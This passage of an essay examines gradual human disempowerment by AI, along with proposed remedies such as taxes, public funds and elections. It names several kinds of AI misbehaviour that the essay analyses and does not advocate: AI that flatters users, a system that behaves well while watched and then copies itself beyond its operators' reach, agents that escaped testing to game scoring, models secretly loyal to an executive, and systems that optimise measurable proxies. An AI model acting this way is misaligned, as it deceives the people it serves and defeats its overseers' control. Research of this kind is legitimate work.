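Davidson then tried to make the strongest case for the view he had criticised. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival groups of countries and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for particular customers. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they spend some of their effort on things of no value to any human. They are also so capable that anyone who refuses to use them falls behind.

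People in this world want to believe they are behaving sensibly, so they adopt ideas that excuse what they do. Some decide that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects. Others say nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. Companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down the danger, because customers prefer it to AI that tells them the truth. A minority objects, but the people most worried about AI are the least willing to start AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that devotes more than 99% of its output to its own aims.

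Leaders might fail to stop this because there would be hundreds of them, and many would hate or distrust one another. They might also struggle to check that others were keeping an agreement. One country's AI couldn't be sure that another country's AI would keep a promise without inspecting how it was trained, and the other country might refuse because the inspector could leak its secrets.

This story still involves AI that serves its users badly, so Davidson also tried a version in which companies know how to make AI truthful and loyal. They might choose not to sell it because truthful answers would embarrass them or annoy customers. Managers might deceive themselves about this, and then nobody would get a clear warning. The few people who insisted on honest AI could protect their own wealth, but they might control less than 1% of the world's resources and lose any vote on how to use the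 rest.

Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the outcome unlikely. He reasoned that AI would have to be accurate wherever customers could check its answers, and that this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep a truthful version for their own staff, who would have strong reasons to want one. He added that culture often changes radically as older generations die, a pattern that might not hold if people lived much longer. A critic replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, once they stop working and fall out of touch, and that the argument predicts the same for almost everyone.

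The second version better answers whether obedient AI could leave all humans without influence, because each AI does what its seller intends and most users are pleased with it. But it requires that almost nobody with power wants an honest adviser badly enough to get one. Leaders often choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear, but there have usually been some leaders who didn't, and here even one rival who knew the truth could gain a great deal.

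### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He examined Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and found that the feedback in both only makes matters worse. Losses lead to further losses, but never to a strike, a new political party or a ban that slows the process.

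Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise change politics well before AI could take anyone's place. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruption may come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

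The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that competition would remove those who held back. That is plausible for a single firm with many rivals, but less so for a large country with angry voters, since its government can impose the same rule on every firm within its borders. Resistance might still fail. Jedlička argues that the future could take many directions, including violent conflict, not that people would win.

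### Is there any sign of it yet?

People would struggle to resist a loss of influence they couldn't detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice in time, and that even within the armed forces nobody has a formal definition of gradual disempowerment to test against. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision and the complexity of new laws. They acknowledge that researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

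*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study with "disempowerment" in its title, covers a much narrower problem than all humans losing influence. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper. They looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. An AI model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions in many parts of their life.

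Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

Moderate or severe risks were much more common when people discussed personal matters. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. In some of the relationship cases, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner.

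Most of these figures measure the risk of harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent a message that Claude had written, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always tell it.

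The ratings are also imprecise. The model's ratings were within one step of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step on everything except the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe risks rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. They couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the chatbot, in who was rating it, or in how willing people were to discuss personal problems.

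Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is some evidence for part of Davidson's best case, that people may like AI that doesn't serve them well. But companies don't have to follow such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged harmful ones.

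These findings reveal little about whether societies are losing control of their institutions. Someone misled by a chatbot about her boyfriend can still vote, strike and earn a living, and even a well-informed citizen may have no say in how institutions are run. The study covers single conversations with one company's product and doesn't compare the product's bad advice with what people get from friends, horoscopes or websites. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured. They suggest the two could be linked if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and AI shifts their work away from what they value. More of the economy and culture would then reflect values that nobody holds. To test that, researchers would have to study what people produce and decide at work, and how often they overrule the AI.

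## Could taxes, shared ownership and elections prevent the harm?

People could reverse much of the harm described so far by taxing the owners of machines, becoming owners themselves, or electing governments that would arrange either. Tax revenue can replace lost wages, but ownership may stay as concentrated as before. Neither taxes nor shared ownership will last if people can't defend them politically.

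### Taxing the owners of capital

The American tax system depends on income from work, which AI may shrink. Ramzanali notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that the law taxes income from capital more lightly. If profits replaced wages, the economy could grow while tax revenue fell. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit yet, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

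Trammell and Patel want governments everywhere to tax capital at rates that rise with a person's wealth. They think hardly anything else could prevent extreme inequality under full automation. Redistribution should be easier to justify by then. High taxes today may discourage people from working hard or starting companies, but that would matter little if machines did both. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than a salary.

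They accept that the tax would permanently slow growth in a fully automated economy, because people save less when the government takes part of the return. Taxing inheritances might do less damage. Around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so they would have saved most of it even with the tax. A tax on land wouldn't slow growth, and owners can't move land abroad to avoid it. But the tax can't raise more than the land earns, and land and other natural resources bring in only a small part of the world's income.

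Another option is a flat tax on everything people buy, with the revenue shared equally among everyone. This wouldn't discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whether they spent their money now or later. It would protect incomes, but owners who reinvested nearly all their income would pay little tax and keep accumulating capital. Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital itself because they want to spread control of capital as well as the income from it.

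Capital is difficult to tax in practice because investors can move it to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all her returns in the one with lower taxes. If returns are 5% a year, it takes nearly a decade before that country has twice as much of her capital as the other. At 100% a year, it takes less than a year. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's factories because they wouldn't need a local workforce.

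Large countries can now put pressure on tax havens. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't report their American customers. But under full automation, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others combined, and the others would then lose too much by punishing it. Trammell and Patel have what they call a tenuous hope that AI will make agreements between countries easier to monitor and enforce.

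### What would the tax pay each person?

Here is a rough calculation for the United States, with total income at today's level and a much higher capital share.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total income | $33 trillion a year |
| Capital's share, at 80% | $26.4 trillion |
| Cost of replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment, at a third of that | $8.8 trillion |
| Income left to tax | $17.6 trillion |
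| Revenue from a 25% tax | $4.4 trillion |
| Payment to each of 340 million people | about $12,900 a year |

The calculation assumes that nobody evades the tax, moves capital abroad or saves less because of it, and that the government hands out all the revenue. Employees now receive 49.6% of total income. If their share fell to 20%, they would lose about $28,700 for every person in the country, so the payment would replace less than half of the loss. The government would also have to replace the taxes it used to collect on the lost wages. If total income tripled after inflation and everything else stayed the same, the payment would be about $38,800.

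So the tax could support everyone comfortably in a much richer economy. But if AI took over people's jobs without making the economy much larger, the same tax would leave many of them considerably poorer.

### Who would really bear it?

Albrecht replies in Economic Forces that workers might end up paying for a tax on capital. He assumes savers want a certain return after tax and will spend their money instead of investing it if they can't get that return. When the government taxes the return, savers fund fewer machines. Machines become scarcer and earn more before tax, until savers again receive the return they want. But each worker has less equipment, so they produce less and earn less.

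The earlier example, with an elasticity of 2, shows how large this effect might be. Suppose again that machines lose 30% of their value each year and that savers require a 3% return on top of that, now after tax. Without a tax, capital settles at about 2 units and the wage at 0.70. With a 50% tax on capital income net of the lost value, capital has to earn 6% for savers to keep 3%. Capital then falls to 1.44 units and the wage to 0.65. The tax raises 0.043 per worker, but the wage falls by 0.051, so workers lose slightly even if they receive all the revenue.

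Albrecht's argument applies even if every country charges the same tax, because people can still avoid it by saving less. He also points out that the more easily machines replace people, the more capital shrinks when a government taxes it. The conditions that make Trammell and Patel worry about inequality would therefore make their remedy more harmful.

His conclusion depends on savers refusing a lower return. If they kept saving regardless, capital would stay at 2 units, the wage wouldn't fall, and the tax would give each worker an extra 0.03. The argument also assumes that the return has already dropped to the lowest that savers will accept. In the economy that Trammell and Patel imagine, the return stays well above that level, so owners would keep adding machines after paying the tax, but more slowly. Most people would earn little from work by then and have less to lose from lower wages.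 A heavy capital tax is therefore much riskier during a long transition, when most families still live on their pay, than after full automation.

### A tax on tokens

Some American politicians would rather tax AI itself. Companies that sell access to a language model usually charge by the token, a short piece of text the model reads or writes. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, argued in The American Prospect that the government could tax customers' token usage because AI companies already measure it.

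In August 2026 Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever came to more. The rates would be 2% and 3% while unemployment was 5% or lower, and would rise if unemployment did, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). The money would create jobs in areas such as housebuilding, child care and elder care.

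The tax would be small at first. A company with $13 billion in AI revenue, the rough figure that Goldstein and Salib use for OpenAI, would pay $390 million, or a little over $1 for each American. A supporter quoted in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) sees this as an advantage, because the tax would raise little money if AI didn't replace many workers.

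An automatic increase is useful because Congress wouldn't have to agree on one during a crisis. But the unemployment rate is a poor trigger, as November's jobs report showed. If displaced workers stopped looking for work, the tax could stay at its lowest rate.

Irwin and colleagues propose a different token tax, which would add a percentage to the price of AI services that consumers buy. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other things, to avoid discouraging investment. As a result, an insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax on that AI.

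Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would calculate how much tax AI companies owed and report it to the government. They would first check the number of tokens an AI company reported against their own records. If that didn't settle it, they would base the tax on the average number of tokens such a model uses. As a last resort, the AI company would have to let auditors inspect how the model produced its answers.

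An AI company could still cheat by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, hiding the tokens a model uses to reason, or pretending to have run a cheaper model. Some AI companies also own the cloud service, so they would be checking themselves. And a business could avoid the collector by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to help find such businesses, but they acknowledge that the problem is still unsolved.

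Casar's bill would tax a company that used an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs. Officials would have to decide why the company employed fewer people, which was hard to establish even for Block.

Countries that taxed American AI companies might also face retaliation. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think countries could resist this more easily by acting together.

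A token tax might miss most of the gains from AI even if nobody evaded it. If competition keeps AI cheap, as Goldstein and Salib expect, most of the money saved by replacing workers goes to the businesses that use AI or to their customers. A tax on capital income would reach those businesses' profits, but a token tax would take only a percentage of AI's low price and wouldn't raise much. An even smaller proposal, a bill to charge data centres a cent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, would raise about $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That is about $5 per American, which might pay for some local projects but couldn't replace anyone's wages.

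### Owning a share

The public could own part of the AI industry instead of taxing it every year. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed this in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to give the Treasury enough new shares to make up half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving the existing owners' stake. The bill covers data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI models.

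The bill would put shares in the companies into a public fund, although Osmonbekov describes the plan as giving them to Americans. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value, less running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing. If the fund held shares worth $1 trillion, 5% would be $50 billion, or about $150 per person. The fund might not have enough cash for these payments, because the leading AI developers have no profits to distribute and the bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares.

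The fund would also give the public a say in how AI companies behave, which a tax would not. Seven commissioners would use its votes and board seats to promote aims such as workers' welfare and public safety. The president would appoint them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to the same party. These safeguards matter because the commission would give the state a powerful position inside every large AI company. That power could make matters worse if the danger is a government that no longer needs its people.

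Alaska has had a public fund, built from oil revenue, for 50 years. According to Sanders's bill, the annual payment to each person was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The money is useful on top of a wage, but nobody could live on $1,000 a year, and the payment fell by 70% in three years.

An asset is safer than a payment because it is harder for a government to take away. A legislature can end a benefit by leaving it out of the next budget. To take shares that people already own, it would normally have to pass a law and defend that law in court, and rich shareholders would have good reason to side with the owners. Owners can also sell their shares, vote on how the company is run or leave the shares to their children. Sanders's fund would fall in between, because the public would own the shares but each person's income from them would depend on what Congress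 decided to spend.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that the government use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the income it produces. People would then own their investments and wouldn't need the government to support them each year.

Giving every American $100,000 this way would cost $34 trillion, slightly more than the country's total annual income, and a 5% return would pay each of them only $5,000 a year. A government would probably have to build up the accounts gradually, starting while people still had wages. The rule against spending the original sum matters because someone with no wages might otherwise sell their shares in a bad year and never be able to buy them back.

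Wealth would still become more unequal if rich people saved more or earned higher returns. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier to pool small savings and encouraging fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Children born later would also need a stake, which taxes on large inheritances could fund. Even then, a sufficiently powerful government could take people's property.

### What voters did in 2026

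Taxes and public funds require legislation, and in late 2026 American voters could still replace their legislators. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that November. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI was the deciding issue for few voters outside some local contests, but found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well. Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies will use their profits from AI to shape policy in their favour. This election is some evidence against that, though lobbying may work better between elections, when fewer voters are paying attention.

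Local votes went more clearly against the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 measures on data centres in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents mostly objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. These votes show that people can block powerful companies, but a town that keeps a data centre out doesn't get a share of what the company earns elsewhere, and its residents can still lose their jobs to AI that runs in other places.

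Redistribution seems popular too. In a June 2026 poll for the campaign group Working Families Power, which Ramzanali cites, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes several plans that progressives proposed before the election to spread the wealth from AI. But none of the bills described here has become law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

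President Trump could also veto them, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). He had seemed more flexible earlier that month, saying he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).

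Proposals with support from both parties are more modest. Osmonbekov describes one that would improve tracking of AI layoffs and another that would give employers a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each worker they trained to use AI. Better tracking would help people notice displacement, and training might help some workers keep their jobs, but neither would do much for people whose work had lost its value altogether.

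### Depending on the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution could make up for lost wages but weaken people's position relative to the state. If people lose their wages and live on government payments, the state no longer relies on their work for tax revenue, and it gains economic power over them. The researchers call this "shifting the burden", because people's economic security would then depend entirely on the state continuing to serve them.

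Suppose the government paid everyone the $12,900 from the earlier example and people had almost no other income. A ruler could quietly delay payments to a troublesome town, and its people couldn't respond by withholding taxes or going on strike.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore see taxes on AI and limits on what it may do mostly as temporary measures. The more income a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries that restrict AI may also fall behind those that don't. A more lasting solution would have to strengthen people's influence directly, for example through better democratic institutions or AI systems that faithfully represent them.

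Trammell and Patel think people could keep some real power after their work loses its value, because the ability to cause destruction can also give people power. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. They don't recommend this, but they think a society could, with some imagination, find a safer way to keep such power widely spread. A critic who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a state might even decide it was safer with fewer people. The critic's point is convincing, and it is a good reason to protect people's peaceful forms of power while they still have them.

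Dependence is most dangerous when people live on payments that a government can change at will. It is less dangerous when they own assets and can defend them in independent courts, or while governments still need many people for other reasons.

### Waiting for clearer evidence

Davidson thinks people may not need to solve these problems in advance. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual loss of influence would be visible while it was happening. By then, people would understand it better, have strong reasons to stop it, and be able to use advanced AI to help. He concludes that researchers might do better to leave most of the work until later.

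In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) objects that governments neglect slow problems because visible emergencies take up their attention, and meanwhile lose the experts and institutions they would need to respond. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people get better ways to challenge decisions. The model is highly simplified, so these figures shouldn't count as forecasts, but the loss of expertise is a plausible risk.

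Davidson's approach could work if the change is slow and people can see it coming. Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario allows nine or ten congressional elections before wages collapse, and their faster scenario allows only one or two. Even in the baseline scenario, the collapse might surprise people, because wages rise slightly until it begins. To see it coming, voters would need to watch how much work machines can do as well as their own pay.

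Waiting also makes sense only if the remedies will still work later. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a capital tax once investors could move most of their capital within a year. AI advice would help only if people could get honest advice and had enough power to act on it.

Kulveit and colleagues' warning applies most strongly if people ask for protection after the state has stopped needing their labour, taxes and obedience, because they would then depend on its goodwill. British workers had bargaining power when they won the vote because employers still needed them. People who secured property, benefits and voting rights before losing such power would be in a stronger position, especially if the courts, police and army still relied on people who could refuse unlawful orders.

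Acting early can also do harm. If Albrecht is right, a heavy capital tax would lower wages while most people still depended on them, and needlessly if automation then stalled. Governments could reduce this risk by passing laws now that take effect only if large-scale displacement occurs. Casar's bill does this to some extent, though labour's share of income, averaged over several years, might be a better trigger than unemployment. Irwin and colleagues similarly want governments to pass token taxes while they still have reasons to look after citizens, and suggest phasing the taxes in only once AI profits become very large.

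A later legislature could repeal such a law. But if it tried before the tax took effect, it would face voters whose work the country still needed.

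## How does this danger compare with AI escaping human control?

Taxes and elections can change what people and companies do, but they would be of little use against an AI system that had stopped obeying anyone. AI safety researchers have studied that danger most. A few people could also use obedient AI to seize power. These dangers have different causes and need different remedies, but each can make the others more likely.

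### How AI could escape control

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) summarizes the argument that people could lose control of AI. AI systems may outperform people in more and more fields, and companies and armies will put large numbers of them to work. Some of these systems will choose their actions to achieve a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, and having more of them usually helps more, so a system might seek power whatever its goal. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system's goals include respect for people.

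Suppose a developer trains a system to run a company's supply chain, and training leaves it with an aim nobody intended, such as keeping one efficiency score as high as possible. If its operators switched it off or retrained it, it couldn't achieve that aim. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to behave well while they were watching, copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach and act on its aim later. If it also controlled money, factories or weapons, people might be unable to stop it.

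Each of these steps is open to doubt. Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", though Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computer science with him, take the threat seriously. Progress in language models may make it easier to give AI desirable goals. Training might teach systems to avoid harmful methods, and companies might refuse to use a system that showed no concern for people. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He concludes that the most radical outcomes would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

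Since he wrote that, some of the earlier steps have become easier to believe. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the state sued the company in November, alleging that it had tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials told it they had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem. That may be a fair defence of OpenAI, but it strengthens the evidence for the danger.

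The number 80 gives little indication of how serious the incidents were, and California complains that OpenAI refused to provide details. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the July attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Wanting a good score is very different from wanting lasting power. OpenAI still runs its models and has to answer to a court, so any control it lost was temporary. The attack is good evidence that capable systems can do serious things their operators don't want, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop them.

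### Seizing power with obedient AI

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI did their work, the plotters might need only access to the system and a way to make it obey.

The plotters needn't hold public office. An executive at an AI company might train a model that appeared to serve every customer but secretly followed the executive's instructions. A company could also keep its strongest model to itself and use it for hacking or persuasion that nobody else could match.

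Davidson thinks a coup and ordinary markets can have similar results, leaving a few people in charge and everyone else powerless. With markets, the elite simply let competition and cultural change continue. He expects a coup to concentrate power more severely, which is one reason he worries about it more.

### Comparing the three dangers

| | Harm through markets | Coup with obedient AI | Loss of control |
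|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Companies and governments replace people because it pays | A few people order AI to take power for them | AI pursues aims its operators don't want, and they can't correct it |
| Speed | Years or decades | Perhaps days, after longer preparation | Sudden or gradual |
| Who loses | Workers first, then possibly most people | Everyone outside the ruling group | Everyone, including owners and rulers |
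| Reversibility | Good while people can vote, strike and tax; worse later | Poor once rulers no longer need soldiers and officials | Good for small failures; probably none after a full takeover |
| Warning signs | Falling pay and labour share, few new jobs, votes that change little | Secret or exclusive access to AI, automated forces, weaker courts | Agents that deceive people, avoid monitoring or break out of tests |
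| Main remedies | Taxes, shared ownership, secure political rights | Limits on who can command AI, checks for hidden loyalties | Better training, monitoring and security; slower release |
| Evidence so far | Economic data and historical analogies | Many past coups, but none known to have depended on AI | Incidents in testing, but no lasting loss of control |

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss people could suffer because of AI. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means people can no longer build a good life, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humans as a species have no influence over where civilisation goes.

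The same distinctions are useful for harm caused by markets or dictators. A woman who lives comfortably on benefits in a country that ignores her vote isn't incapacitated, while a jobless man without benefits may be, even in a working democracy. Humanity hasn't been disenfranchised in either case, because Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. Of these dangers, only loss of control leads directly to disenfranchisement. Markets would cause it only if Kulveit and colleagues are right that even the owners would lose their influence.

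The worst outcome of losing control of AI is worse than the worst outcome of a coup, though the difference may seem academic to someone living under the dictator. A human ruler needs breathable air and farmland, and probably wants other people around, so at least some people would survive. AI systems need none of these things. A dictator would also eventually die of old age, unless medicine improves a great deal.

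Markets usually cause harm more slowly than an escaped AI would, but the warning signs are harder to read. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and used to lead a team at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the early years would probably look very good to the average person, because almost every service would become cheaper and better. The frightening phase would come much later, after the economy had doubled many times and people had to compete with machines for land or power. Cheap services and fast growth would also come before a good outcome, so voters couldn't use them to tell which future they were heading for.

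An AI agent that breaks into another company is a much clearer warning. But a system that could plan a takeover would try to avoid anything so obvious. A year without incidents could mean that developers had solved the problem or that their models had become better at hiding misbehavior.

Researchers can also learn about AI agents faster than they can learn about societies. They can put an agent through the same test a thousand times, changing one instruction to see what difference it makes, but nobody can rerun the American economy without AI. Evidence about loss of control will therefore probably keep improving faster than evidence about harm from AI that works as intended, but that doesn't mean loss of control is the likelier danger. There is no precedent for an AI system taking over a country, or for a country that no longer needs its people. The claim that institutions would neglect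 people they no longer needed rests on theory and on partial comparisons such as oil states.

Duvenaud has been looking for a way to test predictions about slow social change. He and several colleagues were training a language model only on text written up to about 1930. They could then have it predict newspaper headlines from 1940, refine their prompting method until the predictions were good, and use the same method with a current model to predict 2035. This might work for ordinary politics, but it is less likely to work for an economy that doesn't need workers, because the twentieth century had no such economy.

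### What probabilities do experts give?

Specialists in AI risk rate the concentration of power as about as dangerous as the technical risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. The table shows the average probability they gave to the catastrophic level.

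| Risk | If nobody adds safeguards | With practical, affordable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The order means little because the margins of error overlap, running from 12% to 25% for power centralisation and from 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities. The estimates also came from different groups, since 80 panel members counted themselves as experts on power centralisation, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities and 125 for misalignment. When all panel members chose their three biggest concerns from the list of 24, slightly more picked power centralisation (23.5%) than dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

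The categories don't match the three dangers in the earlier table either. "Power centralisation" covers an unfair distribution of benefits as well as control by a small group, and could come about through markets or a coup. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people or design weapons, whether a criminal uses those abilities or the AI acts on its own. Inequality and unemployment, a separate category closer to the job losses at Block, remained at 11% even with safeguards.

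"Catastrophic" also has a broad meaning here. It covers more than a million deaths, a lasting authoritarian regime or a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is about 0.3% of America's annual income. An expert who expected AI to cause a single financial crash of that size could therefore have given a high number without expecting anyone to lose their political rights. The researchers acknowledge that these levels of harm may not be equivalent, and that it may be easier to imagine an attack crossing the threshold than a gradual social change doing so.

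The five-year limit matters even more for harm through markets. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly for most of 20 years before they collapse. An expert who fully accepted this scenario would still have no reason to expect a catastrophe by 2030. A longer period might have changed the order considerably.

The level of the estimates is also uncertain. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered. According to the study, such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. In an earlier tournament cited in the study, forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

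Davidson's estimate concerns a much narrower outcome, in which all humans lose influence even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He spent a couple of days on the subject and calls his notes very rough.

One of his reasons is that slightly misaligned AI might not stay that way. People would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If those systems were trying to help, they should be able to correct the remaining faults over the years that society was changing. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, that would be loss of control in the usual sense. He accepts that AI might instead continue neither helping properly nor resisting.

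Davidson also suggests that, at worst, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed outside, then take control of the resources those systems had won. That seems optimistic, because a person in a bunker would depend entirely on whatever was outside.

Davidson's ratio applies only if every human loses influence, including the owners, so it isn't a reason to ignore harm through markets. He finds it much more plausible that markets and politics would gradually disempower most people while a few kept control. He counts that as power concentration, the more likely side of his comparison.

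Duvenaud's estimate is far higher. He told Wiblin there was a 70% to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning that almost everything he valued would have been destroyed. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave one figure for both. He thinks the most likely future is that society goes some way towards gradual disempowerment and then loses control of AI, or that AI takes over much faster.

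Duvenaud's definition of doom includes some worlds that other people might not call doomed. He would be impressed if competition replaced humans with fascinating AI beings who lived wonderful lives, but he would still count that as close to doom because he, his family and most other people would be dead. When Wiblin asked what his estimate would be if he considered whatever flourished under competition to be good, he said 5% to 10%, for the remaining risk that one stable ruling power would impose mostly bad values on everybody. Most of his 70% to 80% estimate therefore depends on his belief that competition will prevail and his judgement that whatever flourishes under it would be a poor replacement for people.

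These estimates can't be averaged into a single probability because the panel judged harm by 2030, Duvenaud looked ahead to 2100, and Davidson gave only a ratio. All of them take both dangers seriously, but their estimates provide no reliable way to rank one above the other.

### When AI aims at what people can measure

Some cases fall between obedience and loss of control. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the best-known one in his influential post *What failure looks like* (2019). As *Sam Clarke's Shortform* summarizes it, AI systems gradually become more capable and take over important work in law enforcement, manufacturing and company management. Most people become much richer at first. But developers have trained the systems to pursue easily measured goals, such as positive feedback from an operator, instead of what people want.

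A city wants less crime, but it can only measure reported crime. An AI system trained to reduce that number might catch burglars, but it might also make burglaries harder to report. The mayor might then see the figures improve and give the system more to do. If other AI systems write the news and advise voters, and also aim for approval, people may find it harder and harder to notice what is wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The other half of his post describes a sudden loss of human control, after training produces systems that seek influence.

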